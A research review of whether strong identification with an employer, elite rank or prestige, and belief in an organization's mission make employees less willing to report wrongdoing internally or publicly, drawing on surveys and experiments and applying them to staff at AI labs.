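# Organizational identification, elite status and mission as brakes on employee dissent

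## What are organizational identification, elite status and mission, and what counts as dissent?

Organizational identification is the degree to which people define themselves through their organization and take its successes and failures as their own. Management scholars have mostly treated it as a good thing. Employees who identify strongly with their employer tend to like their jobs more, do more than the job requires and think less about leaving, as Conroy, Henle and colleagues (2017) note in *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of identification's less welcome effects. Strong identification may also make employees reluctant to criticize their employer, especially in public. An organization's elite status and employees' belief in its mission may have the same effect.

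An employee who objects in public risks salary, promotion and the job itself, and for many people that is reason enough to keep quiet. But some employees who could afford to lose the job still say nothing about a practice they think wrong, so money cannot be the only thing holding them back. They may be bound by a confidentiality agreement or believe that speaking would change nothing. They may also expect that if they criticized the organization, they would lose their sense of being part of it and the fellowship of colleagues who share that sense. That expected loss is the identity cost of dissent.

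It can be hard to tell which employees can afford to lose their jobs. Many technology companies pay staff partly in equity (shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price), which staff earn the right to keep in stages over several years (vesting). Until they sell, they hold paper wealth, which can fall in value and sometimes cannot yet be turned into cash. An AI researcher with a fortune in unsold shares of her own lab therefore still has a financial reason to stay silent. Compared with the silence of a colleague who has sold, hers is weaker evidence that dissent would threaten a person's sense of identity.

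### Identification and its neighbors

The idea of identification comes from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. According to the theory, people draw part of their self-concept from the groups they belong to, together with the value and feeling they attach to belonging. The overview chapter *Social identity theory* gives the example of a supporter who feels gloomy after their team loses. Because a group's standing reflects on its members, they want it to compare well with other groups. The traits they see as typical of their group can also change depending on which group they compare it with. In an experiment described in *Identification in Organizations* (Ashforth, Harrison and Corley, 2008), psychology students thought intelligence was more characteristic of their group when they compared themselves with art students, and creativity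 when they compared themselves with physics students.

Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael brought this theory to the study of employers in *Social Identity Theory and the Organization* (1989). They described identification as a perception of oneness with a group, and listed the group's distinctiveness and prestige among its sources. Later writers broadened the term to cover shared values, shared goals and even helpful behavior. Ashforth and two later co-authors define its core more narrowly as seeing oneself as a member, finding membership important and having feelings about it. In their account, people who identify with an organization usually share its values and goals but need not, and behavior is a likely result of identification rather than part of it. The narrow definition suits the study of dissent because it leaves open whether a person who identifies with an employer will defend or criticize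 it.

Researchers usually measure organizational identification with six statements that Mael and Ashforth used in *Alumni and their alma mater* (1992), a survey of 297 alumni of an all-male religious college. Respondents rate how much they agree with each statement. Other researchers have since reworded the statements for companies, countries and store brands. *Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility and Workplace Pro-Environmental Behaviors* includes a version for organizations, in which one statement reads "when someone criticizes this organization, it feels like a personal insult". Another is about feeling embarrassed when the press criticizes the employer.

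The other statements are about saying "we" rather than "they" when referring to the group, counting its successes as one's own, taking praise of it as a personal compliment, and caring what outsiders think of it. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale* (Landabur, Escobar-Campusano and colleagues, 2026) lists them in full.

Four of the six statements are about outsiders' opinions of the group. Almost by definition, a high scorer feels hurt when others criticize the employer, so it would be a little surprising if high scorers were eager to criticize it themselves. But none of the statements asks what respondents would do if they learned that the criticism was deserved. An employee who would be embarrassed by a bad news story might hide a problem, or might push to have it fixed before any reporter hears of it.

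Identification is easy to confuse with commitment, a favorable attitude toward the organization. In *Organizational identification versus organizational commitment*, Van Knippenberg and Sleebos (2006) argue that an identified employee feels at one with the organization, while a committed employee has a relationship with it as something separate. They tested this distinction in a survey of 133 university faculty, holding each constant while examining the other. Identification was associated with treating membership as part of the self, while commitment was associated with feeling supported by the university, being satisfied with the job and not planning to leave.

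The difference between commitment and identification shows when the organization is in trouble. Ashforth and his co-authors expect a committed employee to be somewhat insulated from the employer's fate and able to carry the same attitude to another firm. An identified employee feels the organization's successes and failures personally. When the press attacked the Port Authority's reputation for humane conduct, its members felt anger, frustration and disappointment. Questionnaires separate the two concepts less clearly than theory does. One widely used commitment scale includes the statement "I really feel as if this organization's problems are my own", which would fit just as well on an identification scale, and scores on the two kinds of measure often correlate strongly. A study of "commitment" and dissent therefore provides some evidence about identification but doesn't test it cleanly.

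Job satisfaction is more distinct from identification. An employee can dislike the pay, the hours and the manager and still take offense when a stranger criticizes the company. Loyalty is harder to separate, and Ashforth and his co-authors list it among the ideas that overlap with identification. The most useful distinction is probably that loyalty concerns what a person thinks he or she owes. An accountant may protect a client out of duty without regarding the client's firm as part of who she is. Loyal employees don't always stay silent, either. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, observe that most researchers treat whistleblowing as an attempt to help the organization, which makes it a loyal act.

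Identification can also become too strong for the employee's own good. Conroy and her co-authors describe "over-identification", in which nearly all of a person's needs depend on membership and the person may suppress disagreement and support unethical conduct. Employees who seem devoted to the organization may also be attached to something else, such as their team. Looking back in *Back to the Future* (2024), Ashforth and Mael wrote that they would now give less space to the organization and more to other targets of identification, because these often matter more.

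### Rank, prestige and mission

"Elite status" can refer to a person's place in an organization or to the organization's place in the world. Rank, a position in a hierarchy, usually brings both power, which is control over resources such as budgets and jobs, and status, which is respect from other people. A person can have one without the other, like a manager who controls a budget but has nobody's respect, or a celebrated scientist who supervises no one but whose views prevail in every meeting. Researchers do not always separate the two. Kennedy (2012), in *Power and Dissent*, defined power as higher rank.

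The distinction matters because power and status could have opposite effects on dissent. Control over resources makes a person harder to punish, which ought to make objecting easier, while respect from colleagues is something a person could lose by objecting. Kennedy's later experiments, in which people of high rank were less likely to dissent, suggest another explanation. High-ranking people identify more with the group and so judge its unethical practices less harshly, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study finds that as leaders gain power, dissent against unethical behavior declines* (2017). On this account, they dissent less because they see less to object to, not because they suppress their objections.

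Employer prestige is the esteem in which outsiders hold the organization. A new graduate at a famous company has little rank but shares in the company's prestige. Conroy and her co-authors expect people to identify readily with prestigious employers because doing so raises their self-esteem. They distinguish pride in the group's standing from the respect a member receives inside it. Both increase identification, so an employee whom nobody listens to may still identify with the organization out of pride in its standing.

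In practice, these ties tend to occur together. In the environmental responsibility survey, workers in management scored higher on the identification scale, with a correlation of 0.26. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the correlation cannot show whether promotion increases identification or whether companies promote people who already identify with them.

Belief in a mission differs from both identification and a sense of calling. People who see their work as a calling think it worth doing for its own sake or for the good it does, not mainly for pay or advancement. A mission is an organization's stated purpose beyond its own profit or survival. A mission-driven lab is an AI developer that presents its purpose as benefiting humanity or making advanced AI safe. A researcher who feels called to make AI safe may regard such a lab as one of several places to do that work, while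 a colleague may believe that the world needs this particular lab to succeed.

Bad publicity might set back the cause, which gives that colleague a reason to stay silent that has little to do with his self-image. The mission also gives him a standard for judging the lab, because a company that professes a public purpose can betray it. He need not identify with the lab, since people can want an organization to succeed without feeling oneness with it. They can also identify with an employer and care little about its mission.

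### Forms of dissent

Kennedy uses "dissent" broadly, to mean expressing disagreement with a value, goal or practice that most of a group embraces. That would include a quarrel over which database to buy. The management scholar Jill Graham introduced the narrower term "principled dissent" in 1986 to mean an effort to protest or change a practice because one objects to it on grounds of conscience. Her definition specifies the motive but not the channel, so a remark in a meeting and a letter to a newspaper can both qualify.

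The standard definition of whistleblowing comes from Janet Near and Marcia Miceli in 1985. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, break it into three parts: the whistleblower regards a practice as illegal, immoral or illegitimate; belongs, or once belonged, to the organization responsible; and discloses the practice to someone who "may be able to effect action". Under this definition, an employee who tells the compliance office can be a whistleblower, but one who only complains to a spouse is not. Including internal reports makes the definition broader than everyday usage, and some scholars would reserve the word for disclosures to outsiders or for disclosures that are not anonymous.

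Suppose an engineer learns that her company has released a product without finishing the safety tests it promised. In rough order of exposure, she could:

- object internally, by telling her manager or a meeting that the release was wrong;
- report internally, by taking a complaint to an official channel such as the compliance office;
- blow the whistle externally, by giving the facts to a regulator or a journalist;
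- sign an open letter, putting her name to public criticism alongside other people's;
- resign and explain why in public, alone and under her own name.

The order is only approximate. An anonymous tip to a regulator may put an employee at less risk than arguing with her manager, and an employee who publishes her reasons after resigning can no longer be fired.

Public dissent includes open letters, resignations with publicly stated reasons, and critical posts and interviews by people who stay. It overlaps with whistleblowing but is not the same. The engineer's letter, for example, might disclose nothing new and simply argue that a well-known company policy is reckless, and most of its readers would have no power to change the policy. Public dissent differs from other dissent because everyone can see a member criticizing the group. For someone who identifies with the group, it should therefore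 threaten that identity more than other forms of dissent do.

### What researchers have measured

Most of the evidence concerns the less exposed forms of dissent. Bergemann and Aven report that the vast majority of whistleblowing is internal, and that people generally go to outside authorities only after an internal report has failed. Researchers also tend to group internal and external reports together. In a long series of surveys, US federal employees have said whether they saw wrongdoing and whether they reported it. One study that Fischer and Gollwitzer describe counted respondents as whistleblowers whether they reported to their immediate supervisor, the news media or any of the other listed recipients.

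This is a serious limitation for the question of public criticism. An employee who takes the company's failures as her own may think that a complaint to the compliance office helps the company and that the same complaint in a newspaper harms it. Evidence that employees who identify with their company report more internally would not show that they criticize it more in public. It could even mean that they criticize it less in public, if they can raise their objections internally instead.

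Many studies measure intentions rather than behavior, by describing an imaginary wrong and asking respondents how likely they would be to report it. Among the studies that had cited a 2005 meta-analysis of whistleblowing, Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, counted fifteen on intentions, eight on actual reporting and none on the relation between the two. The meta-analysis, by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran, had found that intentions and actual reports have different predictors, and that many factors correlate more strongly with intentions. The threat of retaliation, for example, was associated with weaker intentions to report but not with actual reporting. Such comparisons rest on little evidence. Fischer and Gollwitzer note that each of the main results on actual behavior came from two to six studies.

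Bjørkelo and Bye suspect that timing explains part of the mismatch. Scenario studies measure attitudes before respondents decide whether to report, while field surveys measure them afterwards, sometimes long afterwards. In one early federal survey, people who had reported outside their agency saw the highest risk of retaliation, higher than those who had kept silent did, perhaps because they had already experienced some. The same problem could affect measures of identification. An employee who reported her agency and suffered for it may no longer identify with the agency, and a survey taken then would make weak identification look like the cause of her report when it was the result. Researchers could avoid this by measuring identification first and then seeing who speaks up, but Fischer and Gollwitzer knew of no whistleblowing study that had done so.

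Laboratory experiments establish the order of events and can record real behavior. In one, an experimenter asked participants to advertise a supposedly traumatic study as exciting, and they could report the request by dropping a form in a mailbox. But experiments cannot easily reproduce an employee's bond with an organization. Ashforth and colleagues distinguish situated identification, a sense of belonging prompted by immediate cues, from deep identification, which has become part of how a person sees themselves. Experimenters mostly produce the situated kind, which fades when the session ends. An employee with six years at a company has more to lose by speaking than a student with forty minutes in a group, so experiments may well understate how much speaking up threatens a person's identity. Studies of criticism that anyone can read are scarcer still. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual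 Whistleblowing* comes close to the subject, but it examines what people intended to disclose online, not what they posted.

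## Are people who identify strongly with their employer less likely to report it?

Employees who identify strongly with their employer are probably not less likely to report wrongdoing to a manager or someone else inside the organization. They usually say they would be more willing than others to do so. When asked about telling regulators, journalists or the public, strongly attached employees appear about as willing as their colleagues, or slightly less so, but the evidence on this is thin and most of it concerns commitment rather than identification.

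### Reporting inside the organization

*Organizational Identification, Corporate Ethical Values, and Intention to Report Peers' Unethical Behavior* (Aleassa and Zurigat, 2014) surveyed 244 nurses in public and private hospitals in Jordan. The nurses filled in Mael and Ashforth's six-statement identification scale. They then read a scenario in which a nurse behaved unethically and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report it. Nurses who scored one point higher on identification were, on average, about half a point higher on willingness to report. Identification accounted for 19.4% of the variation in willingness, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44.

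The researchers' explanation is that people who take the hospital's successes as their own see a colleague's misconduct as a threat to the hospital and so to themselves. That is plausible, but it depends on who committed the misconduct. In the scenario it was a fellow nurse, and reporting a colleague protects the hospital. Aleassa and Zurigat distinguish peer reporting from whistleblowing about superiors or a whole organization. A nurse who would report a colleague for stealing medicine might say nothing about a hospital that overcharged its patients.

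*Psychological mechanisms linking ethical climate to employee whistle-blowing intention* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger survey that did not limit the wrongdoing to peers. It collected two waves of data from 667 employees in Chinese organizations. Employees who thought their workplace had an ethical climate were more willing to report wrongdoing internally. Identification helped explain this, because employees who saw a more ethical climate tended to identify more strongly with their organization, and those who identified more strongly tended to be more willing to report. The effect of identification was weaker among employees who disliked taking risks. So even people who identify strongly with an organization seem to consider the risks of reporting.

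Most studies of commitment find that more committed employees are more willing to report wrongdoing. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of research on whistleblowing intentions, lists ten studies with this result and notes an exception, *Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing* (Somers and Casal, 1994). That study used a national sample of management accountants to test whether committed employees are reformers who report wrongdoing to put the organization right or "organization men" who keep quiet. Willingness to report rose with commitment up to a moderate level and then fell, so neither idea fitted the whole sample.

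If that pattern is general, a positive correlation across a whole workforce could hide reluctance among its most devoted members. Most samples of nurses or office workers probably include few people at the top of the scale, while a company that recruits people who already believe in its work may have many more. But this is a single 1994 study of accountants, and it measured commitment rather than identification. It gives researchers a reason to look for a reversal at high levels of identification, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

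A more basic difference between AI labs and the Jordanian hospitals is that a researcher may have to report a decision to the people who made it. If she thinks her lab's leaders have approved an unsafe release, the people she could report to inside the company already know about it. An internal complaint might still persuade them, but it would criticize them rather than a colleague. Studies of peer reporting therefore provide little evidence about how identification would affect her.

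### Telling outsiders

Anvari, Wenzel and colleagues (2019), in *The social psychology of whistleblowing*, observe that organizational researchers have largely overlooked group memberships and the identities that come with them. They define whistleblowing as disclosure to an external agency, and there is very little evidence that fits this definition. Researchers usually rely instead on surveys that measure commitment and ask about external reporting.

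Odri, Volarov and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Whistleblowing Intention*, offer the clearest comparison of internal and external reporting because they asked the same people about both. They asked 220 employees in Serbia how hard they would try to report wrongdoing through each channel. Respondents preferred internal channels by about four points on scales that ran from 4 to 20. Commitment to the organization had a correlation of 0.31 with willingness to report internally and −0.03 with willingness to report externally, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The commitment scale included a statement about feeling a strong sense of belonging to the organization, so it probably captured some identification as well.

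The difference between channels shrank but remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, fear of retaliation and people's beliefs about how much control they have at work. A one standard deviation increase in commitment then predicted a 0.16 standard deviation increase in willingness to report internally and almost no change in willingness to report externally.

Commitment may matter even if the correlation is near zero. Odri and her co-authors suggest that highly committed employees may avoid reporting externally because they expect it to hurt the organization more than an internal report would. Employees with little commitment may not care enough about the organization to report anything to anyone. If both are true, employees at opposite ends of the scale stay silent for different reasons, and the two effects would cancel out in a correlation.

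In Turkey the relationship was negative. Güven and Şahin (2024), in *Whistleblowing in the travel industry*, surveyed 430 travel agency employees about external whistleblowing only. Employees with stronger affective commitment (emotional attachment to the employer) were less willing to report wrongdoing externally, with a correlation of −0.16. This survey comes closest to the question of public criticism, because two of its four statements about external whistleblowing are "I inform the public about the wrongdoing" and "I share the wrongdoing on social networks". Its commitment scale overlaps with identification, as the Serbian one does.

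The correlation is weak, with commitment accounting for only about 2% of the variation in willingness. One reason may be that hardly anyone was willing. The average score was 1.86 on a 1-to-5 scale, which left little room for committed employees to score lower than the rest. Güven and Şahin point out that Turkey has no law directly on whistleblowing and that Turkish culture discourages taking such matters outside. They averaged the two statements about the public with two about outside agencies and authorities, so the result cannot show whether commitment affects a post on social media differently from a complaint to an inspector.

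Another negative result comes from Barbados, where Alleyne (2016), in *The influence of organisational commitment and corporate ethical values*, surveyed 236 company accountants. Those who were highly committed to their company and thought it had strong ethical values tended to be willing to report internally but not externally. They may have trusted the company to deal with the problem. Accountants with low commitment were not eager to report externally either. If they also expected serious personal consequences and distrusted the reporting system, they were reluctant to report through any channel.

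Other results are similarly mixed. Sims and Keenan (1998), in *Predictors of external whistleblowing*, found that commitment did not significantly predict external reporting. Güven and Şahin cite two more studies that found no effect and two that found a negative one. None of these studies found that committed employees were more willing to report externally. The relationship is therefore positive for internal reporting and either absent or negative for external reporting. Combining the two channels makes this difference easy to miss. The ten favorable studies in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* include Sims and Keenan's.

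*My Lips are Sealed* (Heger, 2014), a master's thesis, comes closest to testing identification itself. Heger distinguished two kinds of attachment to a group. A "collective connection" comes from sharing the traits, values and goals that define the group, and Heger treats it as comparable to group identification. An "interpersonal connection" comes from close relationships with particular members. A person can have either without the other. For example, an employee might believe in the company but have no friends there.

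In the first study, 127 students listed up to eight groups they belonged to and rated their collective and interpersonal connections to each one. They then imagined discovering that the group was doing something very bad and rated how likely they would be to report it to an authority inside or outside the group. Both connections increased internal reporting. The interpersonal connection reduced external reporting, while the collective connection had no effect on it. Heger had expected the collective connection to increase external reporting, partly because of the normative conflict model, in which strongly identified members challenge norms they think harm the group.

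In the second study, 153 students each named four groups, one for each combination of strong or weak connection to the group as a whole and strong or weak ties to its members. Their average willingness to report outside the group, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.52 when the connection to the group was strong and 3.44 when it was weak, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Close ties to members again reduced willingness, from 3.67 to 3.30. For reporting inside the group, a strong connection to the group raised willingness from 3.79 to 4.90 when the student had few close ties to members, but added little when those ties were strong.

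These results suggest that some of the reluctance to report that researchers attribute to loyalty toward an organization may be about friends inside it. Heger thinks people fear losing those friends or getting them into trouble. The effects are small, though, and the groups included friendship circles and sets of roommates, some of which had no obvious authority to report to. Students can also leave most such groups without losing an income or a career. Interpersonal connection could matter much more at a company where people's closest friends are their colleagues.

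The surveys also cover each channel separately, so respondents weren't asked what they would do if a manager ignored their first report. Strongly identified employees might then give up to avoid embarrassing the organization, or they might persist longer than their colleagues because they care more about what happens to it.

### Wrongdoing on the employer's behalf

Employees who want to protect their organization can commit wrongdoing themselves as well as keep quiet about it. Management scholars call wrongdoing meant to help the employer "unethical pro-organizational behavior." John Bingham of Brigham Young University (BYU), who helped develop the idea, gives examples in BYU's *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*: lying to placate customers, selling unsafe products and shredding documents to cover something up. Shredding documents is almost the opposite of whistleblowing,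 since it destroys the evidence that a whistleblower would disclose.

Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, predicted that employees who identified strongly with their employer would be more likely to act unethically on its behalf. To their surprise, they found in two field studies that strong identification mattered only when employees also held strong reciprocity beliefs, meaning that they thought good treatment by the company should be repaid. The researchers suggest that such employees may also expect a reward for what they do.

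In *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2024) pooled 31 samples from such studies, with 8,861 participants in total. After correcting for unreliable measurement, they estimated an average correlation of 0.19 between identification and unethical pro-organizational behavior, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.25. The relationship was somewhat stronger in men. Neither age nor time at the organization made a significant difference.

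A correlation of 0.19 is real but small. If both traits are normally distributed, about 56% of the more identified half of employees would be above the median for unethical pro-organizational behavior, compared with about 44% of the less identified half. Guessing which employees break rules from how attached they feel to their employer would therefore be only slightly more accurate than chance.

Wanting to help the employer may not be the main motive. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, compares two explanations for why people break rules. One is that they do it mainly for an organization that they identify with and that has treated them well, and the other is that they do it mainly for their own benefit. Ignoring sign, characteristics linked to the first explanation had an average correlation of 0.09 with the behavior, compared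 with 0.33 for those linked to self-interest. A salesperson who hides a defect protects both the company's revenue and his own bonus, and it's hard to tell from a survey which he had in mind.

This research gives a weak reason to expect that strongly identified employees are less likely to report wrongdoing externally. A person who would shred a document for the company is unlikely to send it to a regulator. But the correlation is small, keeping quiet about wrongdoing is much easier than committing it, and the two could have different causes.

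### How identification could keep people quiet

Strongly identified employees may see less to report, as Kennedy's experiments suggest for people of high rank. Most of the surveys described above could not have detected such an effect, because the researchers had already described the conduct as wrong. Heger asked students to imagine "a very bad activity that you strongly oppose". Odri and her co-authors asked what people would do if they found wrongdoing. At work, employees have to decide for themselves whether something is wrong. If identification mostly affects that decision, strongly identified employees could sincerely say that they would report wrongdoing and still report less of it than their colleagues.

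This problem is likely to be worse at an AI lab than in a hospital or a travel agency. Nearly everyone agrees that stealing medicine is wrong, but informed people disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release or whether a company has kept the spirit of a safety promise. When the facts allow more than one reading, attachment has more room to influence which one an employee accepts.

Employees may also recognize that an act would normally be wrong and find a way to excuse it. Umphress and Bingham (2011), in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, call this neutralization, a process by which people overlook the moral content of what they do. For example, an engineer might leave a bad test result out of a report and tell himself that he is sparing customers needless confusion, though he would probably call the same omission dishonest if a competitor made it. Umphress and Bingham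 propose that identification leads to unethical behavior through this process, but they do not test this theory. If they are right, an employee who has excused a practice may think a colleague who objects to it is making trouble over nothing.

An employee who notices wrongdoing and doesn't excuse it may still stay silent to protect the organization's reputation, but the same motive can also lead people to report. According to Aleassa and Zurigat, nurses report a colleague to protect the hospital's image and their own. An internal complaint seems less likely than a newspaper story to harm that image, so concern for it would explain why attachment is associated with internal but not external reporting. None of these studies measured concern for the organization's reputation and showed that it accounts for the difference.

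Colleagues' identification may also affect dissenters. In their review, Conroy and colleagues link high identification to unethical behavior, resistance to organizational change, lower performance, conflict between people and negative emotions. A person who objects to a practice is usually asking the organization to change, and colleagues who identify strongly with it may resist the change and resent the person. An employee who identifies only weakly could therefore keep quiet because everyone around her identifies strongly. Surveys that compare individuals would miss this, because they relate each person's willingness to report to that person's own identification.

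### Cause and effect

Most of these surveys measured everything at once, so identification may not be what makes people willing to report. A well-run organization could produce both by giving employees reason to be proud of it and to think that a manager will listen to them. The Chinese survey fits this reading, since employees who saw their workplace as ethical both identified with it more and were more willing to report. In Jordan, Aleassa and Zurigat found that nurses who thought their hospital had strong ethical values were also more willing to report. But they tested values and identification in separate analyses, so their figures do not show whether identification would still matter among nurses who thought equally well of their hospitals.

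Fear of retaliation is a similar complication. In the Serbian survey, committed employees were less afraid of retaliation, and people who were less afraid were more willing to report internally. This may partly explain why the effect of commitment shrank when the researchers took fear and other characteristics into account. But people who feared retaliation more were slightly more willing to report externally. They may have distrusted internal channels, or been afraid because they were already thinking of reporting externally.

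Causation could also run the other way. An employee may identify more strongly with her organization after her complaint changes something, and one who is thinking of calling a journalist may already have stopped identifying with it. A negative correlation like the one among Turkish travel agents could then reflect disillusionment, in which case it would be weak evidence about whether strong identification keeps people from reporting.

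Self-flattery might inflate the positive correlations, since a good employee is supposed to say both that the hospital's successes are their own and that they would report misconduct. Aleassa and Zurigat promised the nurses anonymity to reduce this bias but did not measure the bias itself. Actual reports are also far rarer than intentions to report. Odri and her co-authors cite a worldwide average of about 3.5 reports a year for every 100 employees.

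Case studies avoid the problem of relying on intentions because they start from people who did report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of its cases, the whistleblowers were employees of the organization that had done wrong. Only 13% sought anonymity. Possible reasons for not seeking it include wanting to clear one's own name, hoping that publicity would deter retaliation, and being under severe stress. The cases can't show whether these people identified with their employers less than colleagues who kept silent, because the sample doesn't include those colleagues.

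Another reason to be careful with surveys is that respondents may imagine reporting anonymously, which would put their place in the group at little risk. But most of the whistleblowers in the thirty cases did not try to hide who they were, so their colleagues could know exactly whom to blame. Heger did not tell the students whether their reports would be confidential, and suspects that confidentiality would have mattered, especially to those with close friends in the group.

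## Which loyalty decides: to colleagues, to the organization or to the public?

An employee who reports wrongdoing often lets down one group and serves another. A nurse may report a colleague to protect the hospital, or report the hospital to protect the public. Surveys that measure only attachment to the organization do not capture this difference. Studies that distinguish between groups suggest that loyalty to colleagues makes people less willing to report them, while concern for people outside the organization makes reporting more likely. Loyalty to the organization could encourage or discourage reporting, depending on whom the report would hurt.

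### Fairness against loyalty

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, argued that would-be whistleblowers have to weigh the moral value of fairness, or treating all people and groups equally, against that of loyalty, or favoring one's own. They ran five studies with paid online workers and defined whistleblowing broadly, as reporting another person's unethical behavior to a third party.

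In the first study, 83 people answered questions about whether they valued fairness or loyalty more, including whether they would rather have a fair friend or a loyal one. They then said how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a family member for each of seven offenses, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who put fairness further above loyalty were more willing to report, with a correlation of 0.28. Separate scores for fairness and loyalty did not predict willingness. That fits the idea that people trade the two values off against each other, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest effect of either one.

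Two experiments then tested whether the ranking could be changed. Participants wrote short essays on why being just matters more than being loyal, or the reverse, before answering the same questions about the seven offenses. Among 142 people, average willingness to report on a 7-point scale was 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The second experiment, with 151 people, presented the essays and the questions as two unrelated studies so that fewer participants would guess the purpose. The difference fell to 0.36 standard deviations.

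The essays had the most effect when the offender was close to the participant. The larger of the two effects was for a family member, whom participants were more willing to report after writing about fairness (4.44) than after writing about loyalty (3.56). For a stranger, the figures were 5.48 and 5.37, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another 135 people recalled a time when they either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who reported said that fairness drove them more than loyalty, while those who decided against it said the opposite. Either group may have been justifying its choice after the fact, so the last study looked at behavior. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous participant. The researchers asked them whether to block that worker from future studies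 and whether the worker had broken any rules. Answers averaged 4.36 out of 7 in the fairness group and 3.72 in the loyalty group.

Every experiment compared fairness essays with loyalty essays and had no control group, so the results can't show whether thinking about fairness encourages reporting or thinking about loyalty discourages it. The participants also weren't reporting an employer and had nothing to lose by reporting. Waytz, Dungan and Young themselves cautioned in a newspaper article that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets.

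### Which concerns predicted real reports

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) looked for the same tradeoff among people who had come across wrongdoing at work. The data come from a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects fair employment practices in the federal civil service. Of the 42,020 employees who responded, 3,770 said they had seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. The analysis of real reporting compares 1,764 of them who told someone able to act and 1,312 who did not report what they knew. Most of the wrongdoing was waste, such as badly managed programs.

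The researchers reduced 147 survey questions to 14 factors and tested them all together. Seven of the results appear below as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that employees who scored one point higher on a factor had higher odds of having reported, and a ratio below 1 means they had lower odds.

| Factor | What it measured | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Caring about society, public service and other people's rights | 1.32 |
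| Organizational fairness | Belief that the employer treats people fairly | 1.13 |
| Job satisfaction | Motivation and satisfaction at work | 1.07 (may be chance) |
| Fear of reprisal | Worry about promotion, awards and other treatment | 1.00 (may be chance) |
| Loyalty | Worry about harming colleagues or the agency, or seeming disloyal | 0.88 |
| Importance of protections | Wanting anonymity and safety from reprisal | 0.85 |
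| Doubts | Worry that the act was not serious enough or the proof too weak | 0.83 |

About 57% of the employees in this comparison had reported. For someone with that chance of reporting, an extra point of concern for others would raise it to about 64%, and an extra point of loyalty would lower it to about 54%. Concern for others was the strongest predictor. Loyalty was a weaker one, and its effect fell to borderline significance when the researchers controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much money it involved.

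Fear of reprisal predicted whether people said they would report, but not whether they had reported. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's meta-analysis found the same pattern. The survey measured fear after the event, when reporting may already have changed it. However, employees who attached more importance to protection were less likely to have reported.

Timing is also a problem when measuring moral concerns, since someone who kept quiet might later cite loyalty as an excuse. Dungan and colleagues therefore asked 150 online workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Only loyalty and concern for others significantly predicted willingness to report, and loyalty was the stronger predictor. But the study measured intentions, and the federal data suggest that intentions may exaggerate loyalty's importance.

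The loyalty scale also combines several kinds of attachment. It measured how much employees would worry about getting someone in trouble, harming the agency's reputation, prompting other investigations, damaging their relationships with coworkers and being seen as disloyal. An employee who cared a great deal about her friends at work but not at all about the agency could score fairly high, as could one who felt no loyalty but wanted to look loyal.

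The other scale includes the statement "I am prepared to make enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency." This sounds like devotion to an employer, but the researchers counted it as concern for others because employees' answers to it correlated with their answers about public service. They acknowledged that it could mean either. Someone who joined an agency to serve the public may feel little difference between the two.

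Only 359 of the 1,764 whistleblowers used external channels, which included union representatives, law enforcement, members of Congress and the news media, and 272 of them had also reported internally. Neither loyalty nor concern for others significantly predicted which channel people used. Employees who thought their organization was fair were more likely to use internal channels alone. The survey is good evidence that people who care about the public report more, but not that they are more likely to go public.

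### When the wrongdoer is a teammate

Bergemann and Aven used the same federal survey to ask whether reporting depends on where the wrongdoer works. They focused on group cohesion, or how well members of a group cooperate and get along, and measured it by how strongly employees agreed that their work unit had a spirit of cooperation and teamwork.

Bergemann and Aven analyzed actual reporting among 2,901 employees who knew of wrongdoing. When someone in the employee's own workgroup was responsible, the predicted chance of reporting fell from 61% at the lowest cohesion to 48% at the highest. When the wrongdoer was outside the workgroup, it rose from 42% to 59% over the same range. Bergemann and Aven think members of a close team protect each other and the team's reputation, but expect their teammates to support them if they report an outsider. The researchers did not measure these motives directly.

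Reporting a teammate could lower a team's cohesion, so low cohesion might be a result of whistleblowing rather than a cause. To check this, Bergemann and Aven repeated the analysis twice, once without whistleblowers who described a reaction at work, such as unhappy coworkers or a threat of reprisal, and once without whistleblowers whose identity had become known. The pattern held both times.

The same pattern appeared when 33,755 employees said whom they would report in hypothetical cases, but it was tiny. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of cohesion lowered willingness to report teammates and raised willingness to report outsiders, each by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

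The two analyses of this survey disagree about how often the wrongdoing involved the observer's own workgroup. Bergemann and Aven found that a member of the workgroup was involved in 51% of cases, while Dungan and colleagues put 98.75% of the wrongdoing in the workgroup. If the second figure were right, there would be almost no cases outside the workgroup to compare. Bergemann and Aven's second study is useful partly because it does not depend on the survey.

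In that study, 294 employed people imagined seeing a man called Jaime pack expensive product samples into his bag to take home. The researchers varied whether Jaime belonged to the participant's team and whether the team got along. When the team was close, participants were less willing to report a teammate and more willing to report an outsider. The interaction between the two conditions explained about 6% of the variation in willingness to report. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the survey. But the less cohesive team was openly hostile, with members who gossiped behind the participant's back, so some people may have been willing to report Jaime because they disliked him.

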